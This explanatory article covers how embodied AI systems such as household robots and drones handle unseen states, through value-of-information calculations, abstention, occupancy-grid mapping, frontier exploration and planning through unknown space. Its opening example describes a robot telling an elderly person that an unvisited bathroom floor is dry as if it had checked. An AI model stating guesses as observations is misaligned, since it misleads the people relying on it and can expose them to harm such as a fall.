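# When an embodied AI should guess what it has not seen and when it should stop and gather information

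## The choice between guessing, looking, asking and stopping

An embodied AI is an AI system that acts through a body, such as a household robot or a driverless car. It almost never sees all of its surroundings. Walls, doors and furniture block its cameras, and a room it visited an hour ago may have changed since. It still has to act, so it needs a rule for handling what it has not seen.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give a household example in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*. An elderly person asks a robot whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot has not been in the bathroom, but it answers that the floor is dry. If the floor is wet, the person may slip. The robot could instead have gone to look, asked somebody who had just been in there, or said that it did not know.

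Whether that floor is wet is an unseen state, a fact about the physical surroundings that the robot's sensors have not observed. Bathroom floors are dry most of the day, so the robot might start with a prior, the probability it assigns before a given observation, of 95% for "dry". The robot's belief is the whole set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world, given what it has observed so far. Hearing a shower would shift that belief considerably towards "wet". Abstention means withholding an answer or an action because the evidence is insufficient, with or without a request for help. The bathroom question comes from a benchmark that tests for abstention.

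"Dry" was probably the right guess, but the robot presented it as if it had seen the floor, and it did not weigh the small chance of a fall against the trouble of a short trip down the hall.

### Acting on a belief

The standard mathematical model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It came out of operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for AI researchers. A POMDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the observations it might receive, and a reward for each action in each state. It also gives the probability T that an action turns one state into another, and the probability O of each observation in the state that results. The agent never reads the state directly. It keeps a belief b, and after taking action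 a and receiving observation o it computes a new belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum runs over all the states s the agent might have been in. In words, the agent predicts where its action has led, then gives more weight to the states that fit what it observed.

Kaelbling and colleagues use a robot lost in an office building to explain why an agent should keep its whole belief rather than only the most likely state. The robot is almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it kept only its best guess, it would set off as though it knew the floor. With the whole belief, it can work out that it should first read a sign on the wall. Reading the sign is an information-gathering action, one that the robot takes for what it reveals. The POMDP has no separate category for these actions, since every action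 both changes the world and reveals something about it. For example, stopping to ask for directions delays the robot's arrival, and driving on may reveal a dead end when the robot crashes into it.

### The value of information

The choice between acting now and collecting more evidence is older than robotics. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick studied it in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949), where both wrong actions and further sampling count as losses. The formula in use today goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). Howard's example was a construction firm working out how much to pay to learn the lowest rival bid before submitting its own.

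Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the formula in a form that suits an artificial agent. Let U(s, a) be the utility of taking action a when the true state is s. An agent that acts at once on belief b can expect, at best,

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(s) · U(s, a)

If the agent first makes an observation, each possible result y will give it a new belief, and it can choose its action afresh. The value of information is the expected improvement:

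VoI = Σ P(y) · V(b given y) − V(b)

The value of information (VoI) does not include what the agent loses by observing. The agent should look or ask when the VoI is greater than that loss. Defined this way, VoI cannot be negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug. It believes the mug is in cupboard A with probability 0.7 and in cupboard B with probability 0.3. The penalty is 10 for opening the wrong cupboard and zero for opening the right one. The best guess is A, which is wrong three times in ten, so the average penalty for guessing is 3.

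Now suppose the cupboards have frosted glass doors, and a look through them gives the right answer 90% of the time. The look points to A with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If it does, the chance that the mug is in A is 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95, and the robot opens A. The look points to B with probability 0.34. If it does, the chance that the mug is in B is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79, and the robot switches to B. The robot now goes wrong only when the look is wrong, one time in ten, so its average loss falls from 3 to 1 and the look is worth up to 2.

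A less accurate look, right only 60% of the time, is worth nothing here. The probability of A rises from 0.70 to 0.78 if the look points to A and falls to 0.61 if it points to B. Both results favour A, so the robot opens A whatever it sees, and its average loss stays at 3. With this prior, a single look has value only when it is right more than 70% of the time.

### Less uncertainty is not always useful

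Many systems instead choose observations by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is usually measured as entropy in bits, with one bit for two equally likely possibilities. The robot's uncertainty about the mug starts at 0.88 bits. On average, the 90% look removes 0.46 bits and the 60% look removes 0.02. The 60% look therefore has a positive information gain even though it cannot change what the robot does.

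The gap can be much wider. Suppose the robot is told to bring any mug, and the mug is equally likely to be blue or white. Learning the colour removes one bit of uncertainty, more than twice as much as the good look, but doesn't help the robot carry out the instruction.

*Efficient Touch Based Localization through Submodularity* (2012) describes a robot that located a door handle by touching it, choosing each touch by information gain or a related measure. Every measure led to a successful grasp, but the paper notes that these methods reduce uncertainty "without considering the underlying task", which may not require the exact position. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) addresses this problem by grouping the possible positions of an object into overlapping regions, one for each action. Each region holds all the positions at which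 its action would succeed. A robot that has to press a button can stop probing once every position still possible lies inside one region, because the same movement will press the button at any of them.

*Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) applies a similar rule to parts whose mechanics are hidden, such as a part that may or may not click into place as it moves. The robot physically tests a part only if testing before committing has a higher value than committing at once. It does not measure a part's inertia when no instruction depends on it.

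Confidence thresholds have a related weakness. An agent that asks questions until it is 90% sure treats every decision as equally serious. Dong and colleagues mixed two guessing games, in which a correct answer was worth 1 point for an animal and 10 for a medical diagnosis. Across four sets of tasks, run with the 2025 models GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the value-of-information (VoI) rule needed no tuning and matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

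Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared VoI with information gain directly in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their assistant, REVOIR, asks a question only when the expected benefit to the task, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting now. On ambiguous questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. They also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks with the older Llama-3.1-70B. Given some example users, it satisfied 56–59% of a user's hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A model specially trained in when to ask satisfied 44%, and an assistant that always asked scored about 6 points below REVOIR. Language models played the users in these tests, so it is unclear how well the gains carry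 over to real people.

Without a rule like this, current language models are poor at telling useful facts from useless ones. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling vehicles or staff, in which a simulated operator knew facts missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others had the same form and sounded just as important but did not change it. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked any questions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of those that did not. These were office tasks, but the mug robot needs the same skill.

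### Stopping and asking as actions

The robot can also leave both cupboards shut. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treat abstention as another action with its own utility. That utility may be a fixed penalty or, if the agent hands the problem to a person or a larger model, the utility of whatever that person or model then does.

Suppose that stopping costs the mug robot 2, and that the 90% look has a price of 0.5. Guessing costs 3 and stopping at once costs 2. If the robot looks first and the look points to A, opening A has an expected cost of 0.45, so it goes ahead. If the look points to B, opening B has an expected cost of 2.06, slightly more than stopping, so it stops. Altogether:

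0.5 + (0.66 × 0.45) + (0.34 × 2) ≈ 1.48

Looking first has the lowest loss of the three options. Adding the option to stop makes the look less valuable, because the robot's best alternative is now a loss of 2 rather than the loss of 3 from guessing. The look is now worth 1.02.

Asking fits into the same calculation. Suppose a person in the next room certainly knows where the mug is. If the penalty for interrupting them is less than about 1.2, the robot should ask straight away. Between 1.2 and 2, it should look first and ask only if the look points to B. Above 2, stopping carries a smaller penalty than asking.

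### What the formula takes for granted

These calculations depend on the robot's belief, so an overconfident robot can follow the formula exactly and still guess when it should look. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the agent is right. A robot is well calibrated at 70%, for example, if mugs turn up in A on 70% of the occasions when it gives that probability. Suppose instead that it puts the probability of A at 0.95 when the true frequency is still 70%. It then calculates an expected loss of only 0.5 from guessing. It also sees no use in a look that is 90% accurate, because even a result pointing to B would leave the probability of A at 0.68, and it would still open A. So it opens A without looking, and its average loss is 3.

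The agent also needs a list of the possible states. If the mug is in the dishwasher and the robot's list includes only two cupboards, Bayes' rule will never move any probability to the dishwasher, however often the robot looks. Somebody also has to rate all the bad outcomes on one scale, which is much harder for an old person's fall than for a minute's delay.

Sometimes an agent has no good basis for exact probabilities. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) show that under this kind of ambiguity the value of information may be negative, depending on the decision maker's attitude to the ambiguity. Tang and colleagues use a worst-case measure that doesn't require probabilities. They compute how badly the safest available plan can turn out if the agent does not know whether a given fact holds.

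Checking afterwards whether an observation was worth making is also difficult, because it requires knowing what the agent would have done without it. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that finding this out takes paired trials, replays that branch at the observation, or a validated simulator.

Choosing how far ahead to calculate is also difficult. A full POMDP solution accounts for every sequence of actions and observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With 5 actions and 10 possible observations at each step, there are about 10¹⁷ sequences ten steps long. Many practical systems, including REVOIR, therefore calculate only one step ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that this makes REVOIR's estimate short-sighted.

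An adaptation of Kaelbling and colleagues' best-known example shows how a one-step calculation can undervalue gathering information. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with a reward. Opening the reward door scores 10, opening the tiger's door scores −100, and listening scores −1 and is right 85% of the time. In the adapted version, the agent can also walk away with a score of 0. After listening once, the agent is 85% sure where the tiger is, but opening the other door would still lose 6.5 on average, so it would walk away whatever it heard. A one-step calculation therefore gives the first listen a value of zero. But if the agent listens twice and hears the tiger on the same side both times, it is 97% sure, and opening the other door gains 6.7 on average. Listening twice and opening a door only if the results agree is worth about 3 on average, after subtracting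 2 for the listens. In the original problem, where the agent can't leave, the best long-run policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead grows to five.

Some facts also matter only in combination. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a planner schedules rides for two vehicles without knowing that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes. On its own, that limit doesn't change the best plan. But if the planner knows the other hidden facts and not the limit, its plan can be 14% worse than the best one. An agent that starts from the records alone and estimates the value of each question separately would see no reason to ask about the limit.

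Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, use the value of information (VoI) to make longer plans computationally feasible. Their planner branches on the possible observations only where doing so adds more than a set fraction to the value of the plan. Where different observations would produce quite different beliefs but call for the same next steps, the planner skips the branching and uses the computation to look further ahead. They prove a limit on how much value the plan can lose as a result.

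### Irreversible harm and the cost of waiting

The main reason to gather information before an irreversible action is that an agent can still act later if it waits, but cannot go back and wait once it has acted. The mug example gives a rough idea of how strong this reason is. If the robot can shut the wrong cupboard and try the other, the penalty for a mistake might be 1. If the wrong cupboard holds a stack of glasses that will fall out and break, the penalty might be 100. The other values in the example stay the same.

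| Cost of opening the wrong cupboard | Guess A | Look, then take the best option | Stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.48 | 2 |
| 100 | 30 | 2.50 | 2 |

Guessing is best when the penalty for a mistake is below 2.5, and looking is best from there up to about 27. Above that, the robot should stop without looking, because a single look that is wrong 10% of the time no longer reduces the risk enough to be worthwhile. A more accurate sensor would raise that limit.

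When people can easily correct a mistake, an AI can gather information by acting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this by letting simulated users correct the assistant's answers. Running on Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges in total, counting the corrections. The other methods they compared asked more questions than they had without corrections, although a wrong answer now mattered less.

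Gathering information can also leave an agent worse off if it keeps looking after it has learned enough. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a game in which a language model pays to inspect candidates before choosing one. An untrained version found the best candidate, worth 93.29, within the first few inspections, but went on to inspect all 14. It paid 134 in fees and finished with −40.71. A trained version chose the same candidate but stopped after eight inspections, paid 27 and finished with 66.29.

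A robot may have to travel to gather information. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) analyses an agent that must move to claim one of two rewards, one of which has an uncertain value. The quality of the agent's observations can depend on where it is. Its best choice can be to approach the uncertain reward just to observe it better, even when that reward currently seems somewhat worse. For some problems of this type, an upper limit on the number of useful observations can be calculated in advance.

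The robot in the bathroom example faces the same trade-off. While it goes to check the floor, the person may walk in. It can reduce that risk by telling the person, before it goes, that it has not seen the floor and that the floor may be wet.

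## A mobile robot that marks the places it has not seen

The robot that called the bathroom floor dry did not indicate that it had never been there. Since the 1980s, mobile robots have had maps that record which places the robot has not seen. The most common is the occupancy grid, which divides the surroundings into cells and stores the probability that each cell is occupied.

Hans Moravec's Mobile Robot Lab at Carnegie Mellon University invented the method in 1983 to use a cheap sonar sensor that Polaroid had developed for focusing cameras. The sensor gives the distance to the nearest thing that reflects sound, but its beam is 30 degrees wide, so one reading shows only that something lies somewhere along an arc and that the space in front of the arc is probably empty. Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984* explains that the method "mapped locations rather than objects". The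 robot does not have to decide immediately what reflected the sound. It collects evidence for each cell as it moves, and overlapping readings gradually narrow down where the object is.

Moravec and Elfes tested this on Neptune, a robot with a ring of 24 sonar sensors (*High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar*, 1984). Neptune drove the length of a cluttered 30-by-15-foot laboratory using less than a minute of computer time. *Robot Evidence Grids* (Martin and Moravec, 1996) reports that the lab's earlier program, which used cameras to track features of objects, was still unreliable at crossing a room after ten years of development, while the first grid program succeeded every time.

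### From readings to probabilities

Neptune's map held two numbers for each cell, one for the evidence that it was empty and one for the evidence that it was occupied. Both started at zero, which meant "unknown". The final map kept the larger number, so a cell with both kinds of evidence was marked as empty or occupied, and only a cell with no evidence stayed at zero.

*Using Occupancy Grids for Mobile Robot Perception and Navigation* (Elfes, 1989) described a simpler version that stores a single probability that each cell is occupied, starting at 0.5. If a perfect distance sensor detects an object three metres away, the cells in front of the object go to 0 and the cell containing it goes to 1. The cells behind it stay at 0.5, because the sensor cannot see past the object.

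Real sensors make errors, so each reading shifts the probability only part of the way. Programs usually store the result as log-odds:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of zero, and each new reading adds its own log-odds to the total. Suppose a reading would, by itself, put the probability that a cell is occupied at 0.7. It adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. A second such reading brings the total to 1.695, or a probability of about 0.845, and a third brings the probability to 0.927. A reading at 0.3 is evidence that the cell is free, and it subtracts 0.847.

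Elfes (2013), in *Occupancy Grids*, an overview he first presented in 1990, gives an equivalent formula for combining two probabilities without logarithms:

p = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

For two readings at 0.7, this is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), which is again 0.845.

The robot can use these probabilities directly, for example by treating a route through doubtful cells as riskier. If it needs labels, it can use the basic rule in Elfes's 1989 article, under which a cell is occupied above 0.5, empty below 0.5 and unknown at exactly 0.5. Elfes added that it might be better to label a band of values around 0.5 as "unknown", and many later programs use two thresholds to define such a band.

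The starting value of 0.5 is a conventional mark for "no information", and it is often a poor estimate of the chance that a cell is occupied. Most of a typical room is empty, and Martin and Moravec point out that a map with the same probability in every cell fits the truth best when that probability equals the share of cells that are occupied. Barratt (2017), in *Active Robotic Mapping through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a drone mapping a city in which each cell had a 10% chance of containing a building. He started the drone's map at 0.5 instead of 0.1 to guarantee that its uncertainty would fall as it explored. With a start of 0.1, a correct first sighting could increase uncertainty. The drone's sensor was right 80% of the time, so a reading of "building" would raise a cell's probability from 0.1 to 0.31 and its entropy from 0.47 to 0.89 bits.

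### "Never observed" and "conflicting evidence"

However, conflicting readings can give a cell the same mark as one that no sensor has reached. If one reading puts a cell at 0.7 and the next puts it at 0.3, the log-odds rise by 0.847 and then fall back to zero, which returns the cell to 0.5. *A Simulation-based End-to-End Learning Framework for Evidential Occupancy Grid Mapping* (2021) identifies this as a weakness of the method for vehicles, whose maps contain many cells hidden behind other objects.

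A robot should respond differently to a cell it has never observed and a cell with conflicting readings. One look at an unobserved cell will probably show whether it is occupied. But if a cell has ten readings for "occupied" and ten for "free", another pair from the same position is unlikely to help. People may keep walking through that spot, or a smooth surface may be deflecting the sonar. The robot would do better to look from another angle, use another sensor or treat the spot as a place where things move. Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein (2020), in *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping*, note that conflict between readings can help to detect moving objects.

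One remedy is to store the number of readings, n, next to the log-odds. Another, from Dempster–Shafer theory, is to divide a total weight of 1 into support for "occupied", support for "free" and a remainder that supports neither. An unobserved cell has all its weight in the remainder. A reading at 0.7 moves 0.4 of that weight to "occupied" and leaves 0.6 in the remainder. To get a single probability, the program splits the remainder equally between "occupied" and "free", which gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 for "occupied". The table applies both remedies to the same cell.

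| Readings | Probability | Log-odds, n | Occupied, free, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| One at 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.847, 1 | 0.4, 0, 0.6 |
| One at 0.7, one at 0.3 | 0.5 | 0, 2 | 0.286, 0.286, 0.429 |
| Ten at 0.7, ten at 0.3 | 0.5 | 0, 20 | 0.498, 0.498, 0.003 |

*Self-Assessment of Evidential Grid Map Fusion for Robust Motion Planning* (2024) uses a similar representation and gives each cell one of four labels. If too much weight remains uncommitted, the cell is labeled unknown. Otherwise its probability determines whether it is labeled free, occupied or in conflict.

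The extra information does not necessarily make a robot drive better. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (Berlenko and Krinkin, 2026) compared the two kinds of grid after adjusting them so that a single reading had the same effect on the probability in both. The remaining differences in accuracy were small, and a route planner performed practically identically with either map. In one of the paper's experiments, leaving out the adjustment had reversed the result, so some earlier reports of an advantage for Dempster–Shafer grids may be due to sensor settings. But Berlenko and Krinkin scored only the final probabilities and did not test whether a robot chooses better places to look when it can separate ignorance from conflict. Plain log-odds remain the default in GMapping, Cartographer and SLAM Toolbox, three widely used mapping programs.

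OctoMap (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013), a program for three-dimensional maps, keeps unobserved space separate by dividing space into cubes and creating a record for a cube only when a reading reaches it. A cube without a record is unknown. A cube with contradictory readings still has a record, even if its log-odds are back near zero. When the program saves a map in its most compact form, it drops the probabilities and keeps only separate codes for free, occupied and unknown, so the saved map still shows which cubes are unknown but no longer shows which had contradictory readings. *UFOMap* (2020), an extension of OctoMap, stores "unknown" as an explicit third state, which took less memory.

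### Exploring by frontiers

A robot can also use a map that marks unseen places to decide where to go. Brian Yamauchi introduced the best-known method in *A Frontier-Based Approach for Autonomous Exploration* (1997). A frontier is the boundary between space the robot has observed to be free and space it has not observed. The robot drives to the nearest frontier, updates its map, and repeats until it cannot reach any more frontiers.

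In the maps below, `#` is occupied, `.` is free, `?` is unknown and `R` is the robot. Its sensor reaches three cells in every direction but not through walls. `A` and `B` are frontier cells, which are free cells that share a side with an unknown cell.

```
Start            After A          End

???###?????      ?#?###?????      ?#?###?###?
??#...#????      #.#...#????      #.#...#R..#
#A.R..B????      #R....B????      #.......##?
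??#...#????      #.#...#????      #.#...#.#??
???###?????      ?#?###?????      ?#?###?#???
```

1. The robot scans the middle room and labels the cells.
2. It searches the free cells for any that touch unknown space and finds A, two moves away, and B, three moves away.
3. It picks A because A is nearer, plans a route through free cells and drives there.
4. It scans again. A turns out to be in a narrow closet with nothing beyond it, so B is the only frontier left.
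5. It drives to B, sees part of the room on the right and finds new frontier cells there. It drives to one of the nearest, at the top left of that room, and from there it can see the rest.
6. No reachable free cell touches an unknown one any more, so the robot stops.

On a real map, the program groups neighbouring frontier cells into regions and ignores regions that are too small. *Frontier-Based Exploration*, the project's web page, reports that a Nomad 200, a wheeled research robot, used the method to explore and navigate a real office. If the robot has not reached a frontier after a set number of steps, for instance because something is in the way, it chooses again from the updated map.

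Offices also have smooth walls, which can deflect sonar like a mirror. The sensor then reports too long a distance, and the robot marks the wall as free space with a frontier behind it. Yamauchi reduced this problem by adding a laser rangefinder and using its reading whenever that was shorter than the sonar's.

Whether the robot should stop exploring depends on whether it can reach the places it has not seen. Kulich, Kubalík and Přeučil (2019) explain in *An Integrated Approach to Goal Selection in Mobile Robot Exploration* that the interiors of obstacles stay unexplored because the robot cannot get to them. The final map above still contains 13 question marks, although the robot has finished exploring.

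### Choosing where to look

The nearest frontier may reveal very little. *Multi-Objective Autonomous Exploration on Real-Time Continuous Occupancy Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated robot whose planner sent it down, toward frontiers with a larger unexplored area behind them, rather than up, where the frontiers were closer and more numerous.

Information-based exploration scores each possible move by its information gain, the expected fall in the map's uncertainty. An unseen cell at 0.5 has one bit of entropy, so the score is roughly the number of unseen cells the robot expects to observe, reduced to allow for sensor errors. In the example, if the robot expects to see six new cells from A and nine from B, it should go to B first based on information gain alone.

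Most planners also consider distance, so the robot's choice depends on how they weigh distance against information. If each move counts as a loss of one bit, A scores 6 − 2 = 4 and B scores 9 − 3 = 6, so the robot goes to B. At four bits per move, A scores −2 and B scores −3, so it goes to A. Some planners add a bonus for places where the robot can easily work out its position. Kulich and colleagues note that designers usually set such weights ad hoc.

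Barratt tested a one-step information rule on a simulated drone that explored 1,000 random maps and scored points for the uncertainty it removed. The drone averaged 92 points when it moved at random, 251 with the one-step rule, and 255 with a neural network trained to explore. Scores varied from map to map by far more than the four points separating the rule from the network. The drone could sense only the cells next to it, which made the rule's calculation easy. A richer sensor can have so many possible readings that the calculation becomes very slow.

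Kulich and colleagues' program plans further ahead by looking for a short route through places that together give a view of every frontier. The robot does not need to drive to a frontier if it can see past it from somewhere else. In simulated open spaces, the program was up to 12.5% faster than the other methods they tested, but in office-like spaces it was up to 4.5% slower. No method can guarantee the shortest route, because that route depends on the layout of the area the robot has not seen.

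A single probability per cell causes problems here too. A doorway where people keep passing may stay near 0.5 after hundreds of readings. An information-based planner then counts it as about one bit of uncertainty, and a frontier planner that labels cells by probability counts it as unexplored, so either planner may keep sending the robot back to the doorway.

All of these methods aim to complete the map. In *Unknown area exploration for robots with energy constraints*, Bendahmane and Tlemsani (2022) define the goal of exploration as covering the largest area with the least energy. They treat cleaning, which requires visiting every point, and patrolling, which requires repeated visits, as separate problems.

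A robot with an errand may need a different route from one that is only completing a map. In the example, going to A first completes the map in nine moves, while going to B first takes 12. But if the robot has to fetch a mug and the room on the right is the kitchen, going to B first lets it see the whole kitchen after five moves instead of nine, and it may never need to visit the closet. By the value-of-information rule, the closet is worth checking only if what the robot finds there could change what it does next.

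### What the grid does not represent

A more basic limit is that the robot also won't look for the mug inside a closed cupboard, such as the one in the lower right corner of the example kitchen. The sensor detects the outside of the cupboard and marks it as occupied. The space inside stays unknown, but no free cell touches it, so it never becomes a frontier. On the finished map it has the same symbol as the solid wall around it. The grid doesn't indicate that this unknown cell has a door and might contain a mug.

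If the robot opened the cupboard, the grid would record only that something occupied part of the space, not what it was. It would also mark a wet bathroom floor as free, since nothing is standing on it. Elfes noted that cells could store other properties, such as danger or reflectance, but somebody has to choose those properties in advance and give the robot a way to measure them.

Grids that name objects use a fixed list of types. *Sensor Data Fusion in Top-View Grid Maps using Evidential Reasoning* (2022) describes a map for vehicles with five types: cars, two-wheelers, pedestrians, other mobile objects and immobile objects. It also has an entry for "unknown object type", meaning the object could be any of the five. A horse on the road would at best count as an "other mobile object", along with everything else that moves and has no type of its own.

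The standard grid also treats each cell separately. A 10 by 10 grid has 2¹⁰⁰ possible layouts, about 10³⁰, so a robot cannot keep a probability for each one. Elfes therefore assumed that the cells' states are independent, and argued that the resulting maps were good enough for the tasks at hand. But walls are continuous. If a robot's beams miss one cell of a distant wall, that cell stays at 0.5 even when the cells on both sides are almost certainly wall. Chen and colleagues found that this assumption produces "fake" frontiers, and they use a continuous map in which nearby points influence one another.

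The update also assumes that errors are independent from one reading to the next. If a robot stands still in front of a smooth wall, its sonar may make the same mistake every time. Five wrong readings at 0.3 lower the probability that the wall is there to 0.014. That probability is too low because the update counts the repeated mistake as five separate pieces of evidence, when the robot has in effect looked once.

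Finally, the standard update assumes the world does not change. If a robot has observed a cell as free 100 times and somebody then puts a chair there, the old readings outweigh the new ones. With the values that Hornung and colleagues use, where a "free" reading subtracts 0.4 from the cell's log-odds and an "occupied" one adds 0.85, the robot would need 48 readings of the chair before the cell counted as occupied. OctoMap avoids this by keeping the log-odds between −2 and 3.5, so that three readings are enough.

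That limit helps only once the robot looks again. Until then the cell keeps its old value, however long ago the last reading was. If somebody closes a door behind the robot, the map will show an open doorway until the robot's sensors next cover it. Elfes's 1989 system did blur the older parts of its map, but because the robot's position estimate became less accurate as it drove, not because things might have moved.

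## Planning a route through unseen space

When a cell is marked as unknown, the route planner can treat it as free, treat it as blocked, or use a prediction of what is there. The choice affects how far the robot drives and, at higher speeds, whether it can stop before hitting something.

### Three policies on one map

In the map below, `G` is the goal and the other symbols have the same meanings as before. The robot moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and its sensor covers only the next cell. It has driven along the lower corridor but has not seen the middle three cells of the upper one.

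```
#########
#R.???.G#
#.#####.#
#.......#
#########
```

The upper corridor is a possible shortcut of 6 moves, and the lower one takes 10. Suppose the only possible obstacle is in the last of the three unknown cells. A robot that finds the shortcut blocked has already made 3 moves. It has to drive 3 moves back and take the lower corridor, for a total of 16.

In *D\* Lite* (Koenig and Likhachev, 2002), a robot makes the free-space assumption, planning the shortest route to its goal as though every unknown cell were free. If it observes a blocked cell on the way, it plans a new route. An earlier program, D\*, used the same strategy on outdoor military vehicles in the 1990s. On large maps, computing each new route from scratch could take minutes. D\* Lite avoids this by storing each cell's distance to the goal and recalculating only the distances that have changed and could affect the robot's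 route. In one example, finding an obstacle increases the distances of five cells, including the robot's starting cell, while the other ten free cells keep their old values.

A planner that assumes unknown cells are blocked always takes the lower corridor and needs 10 moves. If the robot had not seen that corridor, this planner would find no route, and the robot would have to explore first.

A planner can also predict whether the shortcut is open. If it is open with probability p, trying it takes 6p + 16(1 − p) moves on average, which is less than 10 when p is above 0.6. Suppose the robot can also raise a camera that shows the whole upper corridor, which takes as long as one move. Looking first then takes 1 + 6p + 10(1 − p) moves on average.

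| Chance that the shortcut is open | Assume free | Assume blocked | Predict and choose | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 7.4 |

Looking first is best when p is between 0.25 and about 0.83. Outside that range, the robot is sure enough to choose a corridor without looking. The figures in the "predict and choose" column hold only if the planner is well calibrated. If it puts p at 0.9 when p is really 0.2, the robot tries the shortcut and averages 14 moves.

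Whether a planner assumed unknown space was free or blocked also affected the length of simulated drone flights. *FASTER* (Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) compares several planners in ten random forests. One type of planner flew 105 metres on average when it treated unknown space as free, and 156 metres when it treated unknown space as occupied. Both versions reached the goal in nine of the ten forests.

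A cautious planner can avoid such long detours by looking for a way through. *Safe Local Exploration for Replanning in Cluttered Unknown Environments for Micro-Aerial Vehicles* (Oleynikova, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) combines cautious planning with intermediate goals that the drone visits to explore. In the same ten forests, this planner averaged 104 metres but reached the goal only eight times.

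### Stopping within the space already seen

The free-space assumption costs the robot in the example only some extra driving, because it observes each cell before entering it and can stop at once. A faster robot keeps moving while it reacts and brakes. If there could be an obstacle anywhere in the space it has not seen, it must always be able to stop within the space it has seen to be free. Its top speed v then follows from

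d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where d is the free distance it can see, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. With 10 m visible, braking at 4 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 s, the equation becomes 10 = 0.5v + v²/8, and the top speed is about 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. The robot covers 3.6 m before the brakes act and 6.4 m while braking.

Doubling the visible distance less than doubles the speed limit, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The limit is 4.6 m/s with 5 m visible and 10.8 m/s with 20 m. With 10 m visible, halving the delay to 0.25 s raises the limit from 7.2 to 8.0 m/s.

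To leave room for the robot's body, İşleyen, van de Molengraft and Arslan (2025), in *Action-Aware Pro-Active Safe Exploration for Mobile Robot Mapping*, shrink the mapped free space by the robot's radius plus a safety margin and keep every planned route inside what remains. Their safety guarantee assumes that all space marked as free really is free.

### A fast route with a safe fallback

A planner that uses only space it has already seen has to end every trajectory with a stop inside that space. Tordesillas and colleagues point out that this final braking also slows the rest of the trajectory, especially when most of the surroundings are unknown.

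Their planner, FASTER, therefore calculates two trajectories at every planning step. The main trajectory follows the shortest route to the goal and may run through unknown space. The fallback branches off before the main trajectory reaches unknown space, stays in space the drone has seen to be free, and ends with the drone stopped. The planner starts the fallback at about the last point where the drone's stopping distance, v²/(2a), is still less than the distance to unknown space.

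The drone flies along the main trajectory towards the branching point while the planner calculates the next pair. Its camera points at the place where the route enters unknown space, to keep collecting readings for the next plan. If the planner does not find a new pair in time, the drone follows the fallback and stops, so it never commits to flying through space it has not seen.

Tordesillas and colleagues tested this at a simulated corner, which the drone approached at 4.8 m/s. On the part of the trajectory it would actually fly, the drone reached 6.0 m/s with FASTER and 5.1 m/s with a planner that used only observed space, and both planners kept it safe.

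They then put an obstacle behind a corner and removed the fallback, so the drone committed to the main trajectory. The table shows the number of runs without a crash, out of five.

| Speed limit | With fallback | Without fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 5 | 5 |
| 6 m/s | 5 | 2 |
| 8 m/s | 5 | 0 |

At 4 m/s, the drone had time to change its route after the obstacle came into view, but at 8 m/s it crashed every time without the fallback. Five runs per setting is a small sample, but the trend matches the stopping formula.

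In the ten forests, FASTER reached the goal every time and flew 78 metres on average. It took 29 seconds, compared with 61 for the same team's previous planner. Real drones using FASTER reached 7.8 m/s in an indoor course of poles and cardboard boxes.

Wrong guesses about unseen space still made the robots travel further. In a simulated office, the drone flew into a room and had to turn back. It covered 44 metres, compared with 42 for the previous planner, but still finished about 30% sooner. A ground robot entered a dead end because it could not see the far wall, and drove out once the wall came into view.

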